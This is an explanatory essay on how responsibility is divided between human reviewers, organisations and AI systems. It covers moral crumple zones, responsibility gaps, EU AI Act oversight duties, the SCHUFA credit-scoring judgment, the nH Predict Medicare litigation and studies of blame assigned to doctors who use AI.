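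Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, gives another reason why the operator may be blamed. In a passage that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes, she argues that the main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certificate covers. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be counted as faulty. A manager could be blamed for an invoice system's error in the same way. If the vendor promises 95 per cent accuracy, one wrong recommendation to pay is within specification, but the manager who approves it has still breached her duty to check.

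*Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends an unsuitable medicine, after which the hospital blames the nurse whose job was to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Amazon has reportedly begun to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by more junior colleagues, according to the Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The column argues that blaming whoever made the final decision may be unfair if the employer has not allowed for the speed of AI systems and people's tendency to trust them.

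### Do the experiments support it?

Liu and Li's results appear to contradict Elish. As the AI system did more, observers held the reviewer less responsible and the machine more responsible. Longin's group also found that an active AI assistant reduced the responsibility assigned to the driver.

However, a person can receive less blame than before and still receive too much. Suppose the invoice manager once had 80 per cent of the control over payments and got 80 per cent of the blame for errors. After the company automates most of the work, she has 10 per cent of the control and gets 40 per cent of the blame. Observers blame her half as much as before, but four times as much as her control would justify. To test Elish's claim, researchers have to compare blame with control, but most of these experiments measured only how blame changed.

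Liu and Li asked participants how much control the reviewer had. Between the low and high versions, ratings of control fell by 1.75 points and ratings of responsibility fell by 1.69, so there is little sign of a growing mismatch between the two. The comparison is rough because a point on one scale need not equal a point on the other.

The experiments also remove much of what Elish thinks causes the problem. Participants read a short and accurate account of what each party could do, whereas the public first learned about Three Mile Island from news stories based largely on statements by the plant's management, the governor's office and the regulator. A fairer test would give some participants only a company's press release about a failure and others the full investigation, then compare how much each group blamed the operator.

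Elish's concern is that operators take blame that belongs to designers, managers and regulators, but most of the experiments let participants blame only the reviewer or "the AI". A participant who thought the hospital should have employed more nurses had no way to say so. Some may have blamed the AI as a substitute for the people who built or bought it. Blaming software can protect those people as much as blaming an operator does, perhaps more, because an operator can defend herself.

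*AI-Induced Human Responsibility* supports Elish most directly, because observers blamed the human partner more even though nothing in the stories gave them a reason to. Kneer and Christen's results support only half of her claim. Blame moved from the machine to a person, but that person was the general who had deployed it rather than a low-ranking operator. Gall and Stanton found that players sometimes blamed a higher-ranked teammate more, which also suggests that blame does not always fall on the most junior party.

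The experiments therefore give moderate support to the idea that a person can receive extra blame because their partner is a machine. They do not show that the nearest human usually receives most of the blame, though Three Mile Island shows that this can happen when the public first hears about a failure from the organisations involved.

### Is anyone fairly to blame?

Observers may blame someone when nobody deserves it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning systems make such cases possible. Kneer and Christen set out the argument.

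1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. A driver who maintains her car properly is not to blame if a wheel comes off without warning.
2. A learning system's behaviour changes with experience, in ways that its makers, owners and users can't fully predict.
3. Some harmful outcomes are therefore beyond the control of every person involved.
4. The system itself is not a fitting target of blame.

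In those cases there is a responsibility gap, meaning that harm has occurred and nobody can fairly be held morally responsible for it.

Suppose the invoice system keeps learning from payments that went through without complaint. Over several months it starts treating a certain phrase as a sign of a genuine invoice, and a forger happens to use it. The vendor tested the system properly, the company monitored it, and the manager had no reason to open this file. The company has lost 40,000 euros, and Matthias's argument implies that there may be nobody to blame.

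Robert Sparrow uses the same reasoning against autonomous weapons. Kneer and Christen took their story about the surrendering soldiers from his example. Sparrow says that blaming a programmer or commander for the machine's choice is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He argues that a machine can't be responsible either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine can't suffer. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

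Critics mostly attack the third step. One reply is that responsibility can be shared. No single person controlled the payment, but the vendor, the director who bought the system and the manager who approved the invoice each controlled part of the process. If the vendor skipped a test, the director ignored an early warning and the manager hurried, each may deserve some blame, even though none of these faults would have caused the loss alone. This reply applies to the many failures in which several people were slightly careless, but not to Matthias's own case, in which everyone took reasonable care and so there is no fault to share.

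Another reply is that the people who built and deployed the system are responsible. They may not have been able to predict this particular error, but they knew the system would change in unpredictable ways and chose to use it anyway. Similarly, a drunk driver who can't control the car properly at the moment of a crash is still to blame for having driven. Kneer and Christen mention Sven Nyholm's related argument that people who supervise AI systems can sometimes be responsible for the harm those systems do, just as supervisors are sometimes responsible for harm done by the people under them.

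The comparison with drunk driving holds only if using the system was itself reckless. A surgeon who explains an operation's known risk of death and operates competently is not to blame if the patient dies. A company is closer to the surgeon's position if it limits the payments the invoice system can influence and has good evidence that the system makes fewer errors than its staff did. Tracing therefore closes the gap only for careless deployments.

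Someone could also take on responsibility in advance. Before the company switches the system on, its finance director could promise to answer for whatever the system does. When the forgery came to light, the supplier and the auditors would know whom to ask for an explanation, an apology and a remedy. Her promise would give her role responsibility, but it would not make her guilty of causing the forgery. Whether she also deserved blame would depend on how well she carried out the role.

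It also matters who makes the promise. The director can switch the system off, change its limits or hire another reviewer. A manager who has to sign the same promise to keep her job can do none of these things. The company would be putting her in a responsibility-authority double bind, where she is responsible for something she has no authority to change. The signed promise would also formally make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she has little control over. Porter and colleagues' conditions for a reasonable duty would rule this out, since they require, among other things, that the person can carry out the duty with the support available.

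Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think society can tolerate them if a technology's benefits are large enough. People already accept that some deaths in storms and some mechanical failures are nobody's fault. They may find it harder to accept a harmful choice that nobody answers for, and an AI system's output looks more like a choice than a mechanical failure does.

John Danaher argues that people want to punish someone for serious harm even when no one deserves it, and that they may then pick the wrong target. He calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of a deserving target a retribution gap. Kneer and Christen's results fit his prediction, since people assigned about the same combined responsibility to the pilot and the general when a machine replaced the human pilot. The results can't show that the extra responsibility given to the general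 was undeserved. Someone who accepts the tracing reply would say that the general was the right person to blame.

Danaher also warns that manufacturers and owners could exploit people's readiness to blame machines. After the forged payment, the company could announce that "the AI made an error" and has since received an update. If the director had bought the system without testing it, the announcement would draw attention away from someone who deserves blame.

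True responsibility gaps are probably less common than the argument implies, because people who investigate a real failure can usually find someone who cut a test short, ignored a warning or gave a reviewer more files than she could read. They are more likely to find that person if they look beyond whoever clicked "approve".

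## How do law and organisations divide responsibility?

Lawmakers and employers can assign duties before anything goes wrong, so that an investigator later knows who should have tested the system, trained the reviewer or stopped a payment. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

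### What the EU AI Act requires

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I covers regulated products that may have AI built in, such as medical devices. The invoice system would probably fall outside both annexes because paying suppliers is not a listed use, but a bank's loan system would be covered.

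Article 14 covers the provider's side. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as amended in July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must enable reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
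- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weaker requirement than reducing it. In the résumé experiment, people who called the system's recommendations poor still followed many of them. Article 14 also mentions only over-deference, so the provider has no matching duty to warn a radiologist about the opposite mistake of giving an accurate system too little weight.

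The provider can build an override button, but only the deployer can authorise a reviewer to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

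The Act requires authority together with competence, training and support, which are parts of ability. This comes close to Flemisch and colleagues' rule that authority should not exceed ability. But the Act does not require enough time for review, unless "support" includes it, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A bank could appoint a well-trained loan officer with full power to overrule the system but give her only two minutes per application.

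Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. Article 14 of the Act, which addresses providers, names automation bias, but Article 26, which addresses deployers, does not. Yet the deployer, not the provider, controls the reviewers' workload, their deadlines and the penalties for disagreeing with the AI.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each independently caught 60 per cent of false matches, together they would catch 84 per cent, but they would catch fewer if the same poor photograph misled both. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate,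 although a false match in those settings can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but lawmakers postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

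### When a score is already the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does apply today. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision.

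SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

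The Court reasoned in three steps.

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
3. The score significantly affected the person, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The score is therefore itself an automated decision whenever a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. So Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

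The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the details. The bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were in roughly this position, since they had to justify refusals without being able to see the reasons for them.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan and SCHUFA's score had most of the real authority. The judgment makes real authority a legal test, since the Court looked at what usually happens after a low score, not just at whose name is on the refusal letter. If a thousand applicants have a low score and the bank lends to only ten of them, the score would very probably count as the decision, even if a loan officer signed every refusal.

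How much reliance counts as "strong" remains unclear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court based its ruling on the German court's description of lending practice and set no percentage. A bank that refused 70 per cent of low-scoring applicants might or might not count as relying strongly on the score.

The test also measures influence rather than how carefully people review decisions, so it has the same coin-toss problem as the entropy measure. If a bank's staff reversed a fifth of refusals at random, the bank would rely less on the score but would serve its customers no better.

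The gap in explanations arose because SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies. The argument about missing explanations is weaker when one company holds both the score and the power to decide. The Court's broad reading of "decision" could still apply there, but the judgment does not settle whether it does. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the Court sent OQ's case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this scoring.

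The law can apply even when the stakes are small. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. The Court used the case to interpret the right to information about automated decisions.

### The nH Predict case

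In the United States, a dispute over nursing-home care raises the same question about who really decides. Many older Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance, through private Medicare Advantage plans. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home to recover, the plan decides how long to keep paying. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for several insurers with an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million and predicts a length of stay and a discharge date.

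*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of investigative articles for the health news site STAT, describes how naviHealth divides the work. Case managers gather the medical records, run the algorithm and decide whether to recommend more care or an end to payment. A physician then makes the final decision, although the case manager often knows the patient better.

One of the patients was Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer used naviHealth's services. The algorithm projected a stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded that she was in extreme pain and could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

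#### What the targets did

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target was for case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. The company measured this across all of a manager's patients combined. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target required their stays to total less than 101 days.

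Former case managers told the reporters that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet goals, including this target, and for missing paperwork deadlines.

A target like this can leave a case manager formally free to recommend more care for any one patient, but unable to do so for many of them. Suppose a manager has 27 patients, the number on one manager's list when Ross and Herman visited, and the algorithm projects 17 days for each. The total is 459 days, and one per cent of that is about 4.6 days to share among all 27 patients. If one patient needs ten more days of intravenous antibiotics, that is more than twice the allowance, and the manager can get back under the limit only if other patients leave earlier than projected.

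Even projections that were right on average would not make the target fair to an individual manager. Suppose patients leave exactly when they are medically ready, and their stays vary around the projection with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of 8 × √27, or about 42 days. A manager who did everything right would exceed the 1 per cent limit about 46 per cent of the time and the 3 per cent limit about 37 per cent of the time, by chance alone.

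A naviHealth spokesperson gave the reporters a different account, saying that the 1 per cent target rested on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If a case manager missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into why, but they would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. Chance variation would almost cancel out across 100,000 patients, so the target makes more statistical sense for a whole company. However, the document that Ross and Herman describe listed it among a case manager's goals.

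The physicians had the authority to correct this but may have lacked the information they needed to do so. When staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager said that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

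If the former employees are right, the projection could determine the outcome even though a physician signed every denial. The case managers were in a responsibility-authority double bind, in which they had responsibility without matching authority, and the physicians may have approved denials without reading them.

#### What the courts have decided

In November 2023, patients' families and others filed a proposed class action on behalf of policyholders against UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The company told Healthcare Dive that the suit "has no merit" and that nH Predict is not used for coverage determinations, which it said follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It told STAT that the tool is a guide that helps inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need.

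The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. The two remaining claims depend on whether the company kept that promise.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026). The company objected that some requests rested on the "faulty premise" that it used nH Predict to make coverage determinations. The magistrate judge left that dispute for a later stage. She ordered the company to produce documents on whether its designers meant the tool to replace physicians' decisions, on its internal oversight, and on the evaluation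 and pay of the staff who recommend care. It did not have to produce the source code.

This choice of documents matters beyond the case because someone who wants to know whether a reviewer really decides may learn more from her performance targets than from the software. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, as of 1 September 2026 the parties were still preparing expert evidence, and no court had ruled on whether nH Predict replaced the physicians.

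| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurers wrongly stopped paying for particular patients, including Walter | Judges found this in individual appeals |
| naviHealth set targets of 3% and then 1% | Ross and Herman reported it from internal documents; the company disputes how it used the 1% target |
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians | The plaintiffs allege it, the company denies it, and the court has not decided |
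| More than 90% of appealed denials based on nH Predict are reversed | The plaintiffs allege it |

The last figure, which appears in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, covers only denials that patients appealed, so it does not show that the algorithm is wrong nine times out of ten. Few patients appeal, according to the lawsuit, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. If 20 of 1,000 patients denied coverage appealed and 18 won, the appeals would prove 18 errors and leave the other 980 denials unexamined.

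American law has a standard for judging these decisions. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), which Ross and Herman cite, a judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy. naviHealth says its physicians make this assessment. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reported that federal officials have also moved to restrict the software.

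### Is it safer for a doctor to follow AI advice or reject it?

A doctor who uses AI to treat a patient faces a more personal legal risk than the physicians in the nH Predict dispute, who decided about payment. In a typical negligence case, the patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused harm. The doctor can be at fault for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice, and in the United States a jury often decides whether the doctor was at fault.

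Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors might judge a doctor who receives advice from an AI system in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which the system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

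When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly soften participants' judgment of the doctor. Legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest if they ignored unusual recommendations, but these results suggest that jurors may disagree.

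The experiment presented individuals with a short story, without expert witnesses or jury deliberation, either of which could change a verdict. But if its pattern holds in court, it gives doctors a reason to defer too much to the system. Suppose the system recommends the standard dose and the doctor has good evidence that this patient needs less. Acting on that evidence would be better medicine but would expose the doctor to more blame if the patient came to harm.

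*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) later found something similar for missed diagnoses. Mock jurors judging a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had caught it than if the system had missed it too.

Jurors in such a case see the one warning that proved right, but the radiologist also saw the false alarms. Suppose one scan in a hundred shows bleeding in the brain, and the system flags 90 per cent of those scans and 5 per cent of the rest. Only about 15 per cent of its flags are then correct, so a good radiologist will dismiss most of them. A hospital that buys such a system should keep records of its false alarms, since they may be the best defence for a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning.

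### Sign-off rules and the time to follow them

Employers can divide responsibility more simply by requiring someone to sign off on a decision. Amazon, for example, reportedly requires senior engineers to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. A senior engineer has both the formal authority and the status to reject a junior's code, without the fear that can keep a first officer from challenging a captain. If a change causes a failure, the company knows who approved it.

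But requiring a senior engineer to sign off on changes doesn't give her more time to read them. Suppose she checks 20 changes a day at 15 minutes each, which takes five hours. If AI tools let her junior colleagues write twice as many, she needs ten hours, or she must halve the time she spends on each. The company would have assigned her role responsibility for 40 changes when she can check only about 20 with the same care. It could avoid this by requiring her approval only for changes that could cause serious damage, or by limiting how many her junior colleagues submit.

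Ross and Herman's reporting describes how larger caseloads affect reviewers. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40, each of whom needed documents, meetings and personal contact. When asked whether it had been possible to handle them all properly, the manager answered, "No. It's impossible." Lynch also said she missed her paperwork deadlines because of the number of patients she had each day. These accounts come from a few employees with grievances, so they don't measure how many errors the workload caused.

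Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that the pressure also changes how people work. When time is short and managers reward output, it becomes reasonable for employees to accept the system's answer. In Spatola's own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on them were later worse at noticing even obvious errors. On this account, a company can't judge a sign-off rule by its first month, when reviewers are still alert.

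### The case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green makes a far-reaching criticism of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and drew three conclusions.

1. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases.
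2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency that could not defend a system on its own can defend it by pointing to the reviewer.
3. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The experiments on over-deference support the first point, but not in every setting. The quiz teams corrected most of their agents' errors, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study rejected almost half of the wrong suggestions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in claiming there is no evidence that oversight works. Whether people can check a system depends on the task and on the information and time they have.

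Green's second point is strongest when an agency would not use the system without human review. Suppose a benefits office requires 97 per cent of its decisions to be right, and a system gets 90 per cent right. If reviewers wrongly reverse 1 per cent of its correct answers, they must catch 79 per cent of its errors to meet the requirement. If they catch 40 per cent, the office gets 93.1 per cent right, which is better than the system alone but not enough to justify using it.

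Removing the reviewers would not help the people affected, because the office would return to 90 per cent. The criticism is therefore against using review to justify deploying a system, not against review itself. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine that case and approve or reject it.

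#### Test it first

Spatola similarly recommends that agencies test whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and keep monitoring them for over-reliance. Agencies could run this test using Neely's method of slipping known errors into the queue, but they would need a fair number of errors for a convincing result. If reviewers at the benefits office caught 45 errors out of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 79 to 96 per cent, so even that excellent result would only just show that they met the requirement.

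The AI Act does not clearly require such a test. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could insist on measurements as proof. But a provider might argue that a clear screen, a training course and a stop button are enough, because the detailed duties concern what the system enables reviewers to do.

#### Name one person

Another approach is to make one identifiable person responsible for each system. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that the new rules require a competent person with authority but nobody says exactly who that is. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can also do harm if it lists the AI system as an employee.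 In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, this was associated with weaker checking.

Naming one person as responsible helps prevent everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer has to suspend use of a system that appears dangerous, so the company should name someone who can give that order. The finance director who promised to answer for the invoice system is an example of such a person.

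#### Give reviewers time and protection

Reviewers also need enough time, and an assurance that overruling the system won't harm their careers. McClune argues that the person who is supposed to override the system is the one who gets penalised. The former naviHealth employees describe a workplace like this. An employer can reduce the problem by not setting targets for agreement with the system, and by checking a sample of decisions afterwards to see whether the reviewer was right.

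The cost of reviewers' time can remove the reason for buying the system. The company would need more staff to have someone read every invoice file. It could instead have the manager read the 20 largest or most unusual invoices properly, which takes three hours and 20 minutes, and openly accept that nobody reviews the rest. This would be more honest than having the manager sign a hundred invoices without reading them properly.

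#### Make the deployer pay

The deployer sets the workload and the targets, so there is a good argument for making it liable when these prevent effective review. Suppose a company's errors cost its customers 300,000 euros a year, and a second reviewer would halve that loss for 60,000 euros a year. If the customers bear the losses, the company saves money by not hiring anyone. If it has to compensate them, hiring the reviewer saves it 90,000 euros a year. Making the first reviewer liable would not fix the problem, because she cannot hire a second one.

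The AI Act does not itself determine who compensates a victim. Ordinary law often makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence, but the claimant may have to show that somebody was negligent. A reviewer who did her best with two minutes per file might not have been. Liability for the organisation's own choices, such as setting that time limit, would cover that case.

Deployers can reasonably object that they don't build the systems. If a vendor's unannounced change stops the software from comparing bank details, the company using it may have no way to notice. Making that company bear the whole loss would also give the vendor little reason to test its updates. A court could let the victim claim from the deployer and the deployer recover the money from the vendor, but only if the deployer's contract with the vendor allows it. A small company buying from a very large one may not be able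 to get such a term.
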